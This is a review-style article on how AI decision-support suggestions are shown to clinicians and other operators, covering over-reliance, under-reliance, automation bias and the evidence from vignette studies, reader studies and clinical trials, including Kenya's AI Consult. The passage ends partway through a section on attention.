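# Presenting AI suggestions to clinicians and other operators so that they can act on them safely

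## What an AI suggestion is and what the operator has to do with it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. For most of its history, the advice came from rules that experts wrote down. Much of the newer software uses AI models that have learned from data to estimate a risk, mark a region on a scan, propose a drug or comment on the clinician's notes. Any such output shown to a person to inform a decision is a suggestion, and the person who then decides and acts is the operator. In medicine, the operator is usually a doctor, a nurse or a clinical officer. The decision stays with the operator, who has to work out, often within minutes, whether to follow the suggestion for that patient.

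### From patient data to outcome

Vyonne Njeri is a clinical officer in Nairobi, Kenya, a role in which she sees patients on her own, much as a nurse practitioner would. When a 4-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, she thought he had a cold. Then a prompt to check his heart appeared in a yellow box on her computer, because his heart rate was high. Fever alone can raise an infant's heart rate, so the prompt might well have been a false alarm. She listened to his heart anyway, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the case and reports that Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. She finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time, and the rest less useful but seldom wrong.

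This is a success story, and one success is no evidence that the tool works in general. It is useful because each step in it is visible. The tool is called AI Consult, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it runs. (They work for Penda Health, the clinic network that built it, and for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.)

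The process starts when the officer finishes a field of the electronic record, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on to another. The record system then sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model (an AI system that produces text) that newer models have since overtaken. The model receives only what has been entered, so its data will lack the boy's murmur if nobody has listened to his chest, and will include the wrong pulse if somebody has mistyped it.

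Along with the notes, the model receives standing instructions containing some facts about the clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and worked examples of minor and serious problems. It returns a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider. The officer sees green as a tick, yellow as a ringing bell that she may open or leave alone, and red as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she can go on. Penda's staff, not the model, decided which problems deserve which colour, largely through the examples in the instructions. For instance, they made missing vital signs red, and they relaxed the standard for an incomplete history after early versions produced too many reds.

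The officer now has to judge the suggestion. In the later randomised trial of AI Consult, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), officers were free to accept, modify or disregard what they saw, and visits typically lasted 11 minutes. The suggestion Njeri received was easy to judge because listening to a chest is quick and produces evidence that the model did not have. A suggestion to start a particular antibiotic, or a bare statement that the boy had an 8% chance of heart disease, would have left her with much less evidence to judge by.

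Action and outcome come last, several steps after the suggestion. *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory* (Coiera, 2019) divides the path into five steps: the user interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision, alters the care given, and the patient's outcome changes. Fewer events reach each successive step. A clinician reads a record far more often than the reading changes her mind, and she changes her mind more often than the change helps anyone. The value of each event tends to rise along the way, since an avoided death is worth more than a well-designed screen. Coiera multiplies an event's probability by its value to get the expected benefit at each step, and information that alters no decision and no outcome has zero value. A good result early in the chain therefore does not guarantee one later, since officers might open every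 yellow bell and like what they read but treat their patients exactly as before.

### The main kinds of system

A risk score estimates how likely an event is, such as a hospital patient developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image reader examines a picture. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, including work on software that helps junior radiologists find hip fractures on X-rays. A treatment recommender proposes an action, such as prescribing a particular antibiotic for an infection. An alert appears when some condition is met, such as a doctor entering a prescription for a drug that reacts badly with another the patient takes. A language model can read a clinician's notes and answer in prose, as AI Consult does.

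These kinds overlap because some of the names describe what the model computes and others describe what the operator sees. A sepsis score can set off an alert when it crosses a threshold, and AI Consult is a language model whose comments sometimes appear as a pop-up. The designer has to choose whether a nurse sees the same risk estimate as a number, as the words "high risk" or as an instruction to draw blood cultures. Under an older framework, which *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* describes as widely accepted, the designer has to get five things right: the information, who receives it, its form, the channel and the timing. Of these, only the information depends mostly on the model.

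Clinical decision support began with written rules. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which diagnosed infections, and a group in Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, which worked from symptoms. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in kidney disease, counts both among the systems that laid the foundation for decision support. Both reasoned in "if-then" steps, as do the drug-interaction and allergy checks in today's hospital records. Writing such rules is slow because clinicians and developers must repeatedly extract the knowledge, evaluate the rules and test them in practice, as *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* explains. Machine learning replaced written rules with patterns found in past patients' data. At first people still chose the variables. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then made it possible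 to learn directly from raw images and signals, and large language models added free text. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) traces this development in detail.

Penda went through a short version of this history. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees for some common conditions to its records. In February 2024 it added a language model that commented when an officer pressed a button, and in January 2025 it moved to the version that runs in the background. But rules still account for most decision support in antibiotic prescribing, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*.

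A clinician who doubts a rule can look it up and see whether it fits the patient. Karraz and Shahin (2026) point out in *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating these systems, that learned patterns are often hard to trace this way. The clinician can still compare the suggestion with the patient, but may be unable to follow how the model reached it.

### Four possible results

Suppose, to keep things simple, that a suggestion is either right or wrong and that the operator either follows it or does not.

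| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The operator does not follow it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance means following a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a right one. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) illustrates under-reliance with a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. Appropriate reliance means following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, so an operator who always follows or always refuses can do only one of the two.

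When Njeri had to decide, she knew that a yellow box had appeared, but she could find out only afterwards which column she was in. A louder colour or more confident wording may persuade operators to follow more suggestions, but unless it also helps them tell right suggestions from wrong ones, it will tend to move cases into the upper row in both columns, reducing under-reliance but increasing over-reliance. Nearly every choice about presentation has this problem. Which error does more harm also varies from case to case. Following the prompt about the boy's heart would have wasted a minute if it had been wrong, whereas ignoring it when it was right would have sent home a child with a heart defect. When a suggestion is to stop a drug, wrongly following it could easily do more harm than wrongly ignoring it, because the patient may need the drug.

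The table leaves out what the operator thought before seeing the suggestion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, shows why that matters. If the officer already meant to listen to the boy's heart, the record would still show a correct prompt followed by a correct action, but the prompt would have contributed nothing. Some researchers therefore ask for a first judgement, show the suggestion and then ask for a final decision. They look mainly at cases where the first judgement and the suggestion conflict. Relative AI reliance measures how often an operator who started out wrong switches to correct advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often an operator who started out right keeps that judgement despite wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the first judgement and the suggestion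 agree, the final decision does not show whether the operator relied on the AI.

Written advice fits the table less well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts how measures that count acceptance and rejection developed around models that predict a single label. A paragraph from a language model may contain a correct diagnosis and a wrong dose, and a sensible doctor would accept the diagnosis and reject the dose. When Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review AI Consult's red alerts, they used a scale from safe and appropriate to unsafe and inappropriate, and recorded whether the officer had followed the advice fully, partly or not at all. These categories are messier than the table's four cells but probably closer to what happens in a clinic.

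### Two forms of automation bias

Over-reliance happens in a particular case. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight. The two are worth distinguishing because an operator can examine a wrong suggestion carefully, find it plausible on the evidence and follow it without any bias.

Automation bias takes two forms, which *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) defines in terms of drug alerts. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor leaves a safe medicine off a prescription because of a false warning. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when no warning appears and a doctor prescribes a drug that the patient should never have.

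Omission is the harder of the two to notice. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), a nursing editorial, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". Karraz and Shahin use the term AI omission trust for treating the absence of an alert as positive reassurance. They imagine an image reader that detects 95% of lung nodules. When it misses one of the other 5%, the radiologist sees a clean result, looks less hard and misses the nodule too, and the hospital records an ordinary human oversight. They present this as distinct from automation bias, which seems overstated, since the usual definition has always included omission errors. Their point about records is more valuable, because a missing alert, unlike a wrong one, usually leaves no trace that somebody can investigate later. AI Consult's green tick makes the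 absence of a warning visible. Penda intended it to confirm that the tool was running, but an officer in a hurry could easily read it as confirmation that the patient is well.

This also applies outside medicine. Research on automation bias began in aviation, with pilots and their cockpit aids, and *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* lists bail decisions and the military among the fields it later spread to. Emergency dispatchers face the same choice when software proposes a priority for a call, as do rota planners when it proposes who should work which shift. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and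 lost much of their potential benefit. Engineers often call these failures misuse and disuse, after a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley.

### How researchers study the problem

Wrong suggestions are hard to study in a working clinic, because nobody knows at the time which ones are wrong, and it would be unethical to plant a false drug warning in a real patient's record. A vignette experiment avoids both problems by having people make decisions about written or pictured cases. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students each prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated prescribing system. Every case included one drug that the patient should not have. In some cases the system warned about that drug, in some it gave no support, and in some it missed that drug and warned about a safe one. The experimenters knew which advice was wrong, so they could count both commission and omission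 errors.

This makes the experiment less realistic. The students had no real patient to harm and no other patients waiting, and whenever the alerts were faulty, they were faulty twice in one case. Many experiments are even less like practice. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance, from all fields, that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices and seven used a simulated AI. Such work can show that one screen leads people to follow wrong advice more often than another does, but it is a poor guide to how often a consultant on a ward will do so.

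In a reader study, which is closer to the job, clinicians interpret real images with and without the AI, and the investigators compare their answers with an established diagnosis. Often the same reader sees each case both ways, with a gap between readings so that the first fades from memory. Strong and colleagues found that 42 of the 67 diagnostic studies comparing clinicians alone with clinicians using AI had many readers or used readers as their own comparison. These comparisons isolate the effect of the AI well, but the investigators may choose how often it errs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes this point about a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the supposed AI was simulated and gave a wrong category for 12 of 40 images. Results from such a study show how radiologists respond to errors at that rate, but a deployed product may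 err much less often.

Only studies in live care can measure how AI suggestions affect patients' outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer would apply what she had learned from the tool to patients she saw without it. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of physicians judged whether treatment had failed. Such trials need many patients because bad outcomes are rare in primary care. The investigators expected treatment to fail in 2% of visits and planned for 9,000 patients to detect a halving of that rate. They would have needed more than 100,000 to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

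Besides its small size, the trial is limited because it compared officers who had the whole tool with officers who had none of it. Any difference in outcomes, or the lack of one, therefore reflects the combined effect of the model, the colours, the wording and the timing. Researchers would have to randomise officers between two versions of the screen that differ only in the yellow bell to measure what the bell contributes.

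## When an operator with an AI does better than either alone

A clinician who sees an AI's suggestion may do better than she would alone, and the two together may also do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call the first result human augmentation and reserve human–AI synergy for a pair that outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, since a weak doctor who copies a strong model will improve. Synergy requires the doctor to correct more of the model's errors than she introduces.

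### Joint accuracy

Suppose the AI makes a suggestion in every case and is right in a share a of them. Let h1 be the operator's final accuracy in the cases where the AI is right, and h0 her final accuracy in the cases where it is wrong. Every case falls into one group or the other, so the accuracy of the pair, T, is

T = a·h1 + (1 − a)·h0

The AI alone scores a. Subtracting a from both sides gives T − a = (1 − a)·h0 − a·(1 − h1). The first term is the share of all cases in which the operator corrects a wrong suggestion, and the second is the share in which she ends up wrong despite a right one. The pair therefore beats the AI only if

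(1 − a)·h0 > a·(1 − h1)

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and an operator using it reaches the right decision in 30% of the cases it gets wrong. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 100 errors, and she corrects 30 of them. If she is right in 95% of the other 900 cases, she gets 45 wrong that the AI got right, and the pair's accuracy is 88.5%, lower than the AI's alone. If she is right in 98% of them, she gets only 18 wrong, and the pair's accuracy is 91.2%. An operator who corrects 30% of this AI's errors therefore improves on its accuracy only if she is also right in more than about 96.7% of the cases it gets right.

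Under-reliance does more harm as models improve, because the operator has fewer errors to correct and more correct suggestions to wrongly reject. The table below varies the AI and keeps the operator the same (h1 = 0.95, h0 = 0.30).

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right suggestions spoiled per 1,000 cases | Pair's accuracy | h1 needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 90 | 35 | 0.755 | 0.871 |
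| 0.90 | 30 | 45 | 0.885 | 0.967 |
| 0.99 | 3 | about 50 | about 0.944 | 0.997 |

She adds more than five points to the weakest AI and takes almost five away from the strongest. Real operators would probably follow a better model more readily, which would raise h1. But a very good model's few errors may be harder to spot, which would lower h0.

The formula also shows how far h0 can fall for each point that h1 gains before accuracy drops. The limit is a/(1 − a) points, which is three when the AI is right 75% of the time and nine when it is right 90% of the time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used this ratio to analyse an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. Between the plainest display and the richest, the rate at which participants followed right advice (h1) rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the rate at which they overrode wrong advice (h0) fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. h0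 therefore fell by a little less than one point for each point that h1 gained, almost exactly as it would if participants had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

Since they could have afforded to lose three, their accuracy still rose, from about 62% to 67%. A designer who looked only at accuracy would choose the richer display, although it did nothing to help people tell good advice from bad. (They would have scored 75% by following the AI every time.)

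Another weakness of accuracy is that it counts every error the same. The operator who scored 0.885 corrected 30 of the AI's errors but got 45 cases wrong that the AI had got right. If the 30 were missed cancers and the 45 were unnecessary repeat scans, most patients would prefer the operator with the AI, even though the AI alone is more accurate. Her involvement reduces harm in this example if the errors she removes are, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as those she adds. Vaccaro and colleagues raise this problem for radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful, and they suggest composite measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. The same reasoning can count against a pair that is more accurate than the AI alone. At 0.912, the operator still gets 18 cases wrong that the AI had got right, and if those were emergencies,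 the extra accuracy would not make up for the harm.

### What the operator brings

Neither h1 nor h0 is a fixed trait of a person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, build joint accuracy out of smaller parts. Let p be the operator's accuracy before she sees the suggestion. Let r be her relative AI reliance (how often she gives up a wrong first answer for right advice) and s her relative self-reliance (how often she keeps a right one against wrong advice). If she and the AI make their errors independently, and she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, then

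h1 = p + (1 − p)·r and h0 = p·s

On these assumptions, h0 cannot exceed p, so an operator who would get 40% of cases right unaided can correct at most 40% of the AI's errors, however sceptical she is.

Berger and colleagues estimated the two rates from ten datasets, which include skin cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of faked videos. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%. They mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong, and because the AI was right 77% of the time, this led to many avoidable errors. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, had settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. This procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though it needed the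 second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

The dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows where the losses occur. It had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts before a language model replies. In the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (a = 0.875). The physicians finished with the right answer in 577 of those 644 (h1 = 0.896) and in 31 of the 92 where CORA was wrong (h0 = 0.337), so their overall score with CORA was 0.826.

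The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but went wrong on 67 questions that CORA had answered correctly. In 61 of those 67, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's correct one. Most of the shortfall against CORA alone therefore came from under-reliance, although the paper's title warns of false reliance.

The independence assumption also fails here. The physicians' first answers were right on 73% of the questions that CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong, because some questions were hard for both. A second opinion is less useful when it tends to be wrong about the same patients. If the errors had been independent, h0 would have been about 0.46 instead of 0.34.

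### Measures of reliance

Many studies do not report h1 and h0, and the measures they use instead can make very different behaviour look alike.

Agreement, the share of final decisions that match the suggestion, is the easiest measure to collect because it requires neither a first judgement nor a known right answer, but it does not measure accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in six of nine cases and the operator agrees with it in six, an agreement rate of two-thirds. If she accepts the six right suggestions and decides the other three cases correctly herself, she gets all nine right. If she accepts all three wrong suggestions and only three of the right ones, she gets three right.

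*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians had access to the list when they chose, this rate doesn't measure how often they or the AI were right. Exact agreement can also miss some of the AI's influence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that advice may lead a doctor to choose a similar treatment that the AI did not mention.

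The switching rate is the share of cases in which the operator changes her first decision after seeing the suggestion. It leaves out people who already agreed with the AI, but it counts changes for the worse and for the better alike. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, it would add the 110 answers that changed from wrong to right to the 23 that changed from right to wrong.

For quantities such as a drug dose, researchers use the weight of advice:

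weight of advice = (final value − first value) / (suggested value − first value)

A doctor who planned to give 10 mg, saw a suggestion of 20 mg and chose 15 mg has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. An average of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway, or that half of them adopted the suggestion and the rest kept their original dose. The weight also doesn't indicate whether 20 mg was a safe dose. When a doctor's planned dose equals the suggested dose, the formula divides by zero, so those cases are excluded.

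Of these measures, only separate rates for right and wrong advice distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance. Calculating them requires a reliable correct answer for each case and a decent number of wrong suggestions, but a good AI makes few. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians kept their right answers against wrong advice 64.6% of the time, but that figure is based on 48 decisions (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). The rates also don't measure harm.

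Some studies give operators only correct advice, so they can measure h1 but not h0. An operator who followed every suggestion without reading the case would get a perfect score. The review of teleconsultation includes a randomised study of this kind, in which 121 clinicians assessed strep throat with several AI displays. The displays improved their predictions, but the researchers had intended all the advice to be correct. If such a study found an h1 of 0.98 for an AI that is right 90% of the time in practice, the pair's real accuracy could be anywhere from 0.882, if operators never caught an error, to 0.982, if they caught them all. A hospital could not learn from the study whether the pair would beat the AI alone, or whether a more persuasive display was safer.

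In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Only 13 separated their results by whether the AI was right. Eighteen recorded what clinicians did with the advice, most often as simple agreement (eight studies), and just two looked specifically at agreement with wrong advice. Five studies measured attitudes, actions and performance together, and two took place in real clinics. Because the studies recorded so little about how clinicians used the advice, it is hard to say why an AI helped in one study and not in another.

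In the review, nine studies found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Experts followed the AI less often in five of the ten studies that examined this. Jackson and colleagues think this pattern partly makes sense, because the clinicians with the least to gain also trusted the AI least. Their caution is reasonable as long as experts outperform the AI, but once the AI outperforms experts too, that caution becomes the kind of under-reliance that the formula penalises most.

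### From 2024 to 2026

The best-known summary of the older evidence, by Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. Humans working with an AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The first figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing a benefit over humans alone were more likely to be published.

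The average combines two opposite results. The pair tended to beat both the human and the AI when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, whereas people looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. This fits the limit on h0, since people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little ability to correct the AI.

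Participants in most of these experiments also had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants were told the right answer after each case. Joint results tended to be better in those ten, though the evidence is tentative. None of them directly compared feedback with no feedback, so the difference may have other causes.

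In medicine, the study that attracted the most attention was *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult cases. Half could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. The physicians with ChatGPT scored 76.3% and the others 73.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT alone scored about 92%. These scores measure reasoning, with points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps, although Barney's article from one of the hospitals involved, *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses*, reports them as diagnostic accuracy.

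The model also had an advantage because a researcher gave it the cases with a carefully developed prompt, while the physicians had to write their own prompts. Ineffective prompting might explain the gap, as might physicians dismissing good suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

Later trials have had more favourable results for physicians working with AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five patient-management cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another randomised study, physicians included the right diagnosis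 among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment. *From Tool to Teammate* tested two ways of working with a customised GPT-4, and physicians who used it also did better than colleagues who had only conventional resources.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the newer trials on this question. Ninety-seven clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, diagnosed complex written cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed set of suggestions from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. In 178 instances the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the clinician corrected the answer in only 85 of them.

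Bentegeac and colleagues also report that just one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was right, because they make up about a quarter of the AI group's answers, which is also the share that were right at first. If so, the figure overstates how well people resisted bad advice.

The table lists the four studies that allow a comparison of unaided clinicians, the model alone, and clinicians assisted by the model. The last column gives the difference between assisted and unaided clinicians as a share of the difference between the model and unaided clinicians.

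| Study | Clinicians without the AI | Clinicians with the AI | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% | about a tenth |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (reasoning score) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | about half and two-thirds |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (right diagnosis in top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | about half |
| Chanda and colleagues (right answer) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | about 70% |

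Augmentation is now a fairly common result, but none of the four studies showed synergy. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two meta-analyses from 2026 that also find a benefit on average, though with wide variation and a substantial risk of bias. The larger gains since 2024 cannot safely be credited to better presentation, because the tasks, models and comparison groups changed as well. For example, Goh and colleagues' control group had reference sources, but Bentegeac and colleagues' did not. Chanda and colleagues had no control group, so some of their physicians' improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

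Models alone have moved further ahead of clinicians on written cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), physicians scored 66.9 out of 100 for their choice of diagnostic tests and Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* found a similar gap in Kenya, where clinicians averaged 2.86 for following guidelines and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. Neither study tested clinicians and models together, but by the arithmetic above, a wider gap makes it harder for the two together to outperform the model alone.

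These contests favour the model in one respect. Somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them up, so the clinician and the model have the same information and the clinician has little to add. In a clinic the operator can collect new evidence, as Njeri did when she listened to the boy's chest, and that is probably the best way to raise h0. But it does not guarantee better outcomes. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues found treatment failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference. That trial had no AI-alone group, and could hardly have had one, because the software cannot physically examine patients.

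## Why operators accept wrong suggestions and reject right ones

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study both followed wrong suggestions and rejected right ones. Researchers have tended to study these errors separately, calling the first automation bias and the second algorithm aversion, and the usual explanation for one seems to rule out the other. A good explanation has to allow for the same person making both errors.

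### From the cockpit to the clinic

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. They and their colleagues had people fly simulated aircraft with an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that people with only the ordinary gauges noticed, and some obeyed the aid when the gauges contradicted it. Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes that remark and gives a medical example. When software wrongly read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases and gave unnecessary drugs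 because of it in a tenth of cases.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews of the older medical evidence. A 2012 review found that clinicians dropped a correct judgement in favour of wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and a 2017 review found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26%.

In the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed a new AI product had chosen, though no AI was used. The first 10 categories were all correct, which made the supposed product seem reliable, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The two middle columns below show how often the radiologists chose the right category, as *Augmentation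 or erosion?* reports. The last column combines these figures for all 40 images, using the formula for joint accuracy.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who simply copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced beat that, and barely.

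The suggestions almost certainly swayed the radiologists, because the researchers chose which images would carry a wrong category. It is less clear whether the experiment overstates or understates the effect in a clinic. With no patient at risk, the radiologists may have been less careful, but they also saw more errors than a commercial product would make, which gave them more chances to grow suspicious. Real errors also tend to occur on images that people find hard, whereas an experimenter can put one on any image.

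Wrong advice can also mislead physicians when they believe it comes from a human. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) gave physicians the same advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. The study used only eight cases and had many inexperienced participants, but it suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias is how people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

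### Anchoring on the first answer seen

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements too close to an initial piece of information. A pathologist who reads "60%" before forming her own view may start from 60 and adjust too little.

Rosbach and colleagues looked for this among 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The figure matters because laboratory tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and direct DNA sequencing requires about 25% tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, the same 20 with estimates from a working AI. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers then modelled the second estimate as a mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

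second estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

A weight of 0.44 doesn't by itself show an anchoring bias because, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, it is sensible to move about halfway towards an independent adviser who is as good as you are. Their better evidence is that the experts still moved towards poor AI estimates, though less strongly than towards good ones. The design also has a problem, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. The AI's estimates follow the true percentages to some extent, and so would a second unaided estimate. The statistical model would therefore have given the AI some weight even if the experts had never seen its output.

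With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But in 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, and 38 of those changes were wrong while 29 were right. Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases in which the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

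Evidence conflicts on whether hiding the suggestion until the operator has answered greatly reduces over-reliance, as it should if anchoring on the first answer is the main cause. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists studied by Pesapane and colleagues followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and 33.9% when they saw it second. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes physicians who deferred noticeably more when the AI came first.

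### Saving effort

Checking a plausible suggestion takes much more work than accepting it. If this is why operators rely too much on suggestions, time pressure should make them do so more. Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Average reliance, measured on a scale much like the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

Wrong advice overturned right judgements 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. Findings on time pressure from other fields are mixed, and some studies found that people relied on automation less when time was short. A countdown also only crudely imitates the pressure in a clinic, which comes from the number of patients still waiting.

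The effort needed to check a suggestion may matter more than time pressure. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis can take as much reasoning as reaching one. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may be why AI has helped more clearly with finding polyps and breast cancers than with open-ended diagnosis. No study has tested the idea directly, but it fits Njeri's case, in which checking was quick.

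### Attention drawn away from the evidence

Operators may look less carefully at the parts of an image that the AI has left unmarked. Even without an AI, radiologists can miss obvious things when their attention is elsewhere. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists didn't notice it.

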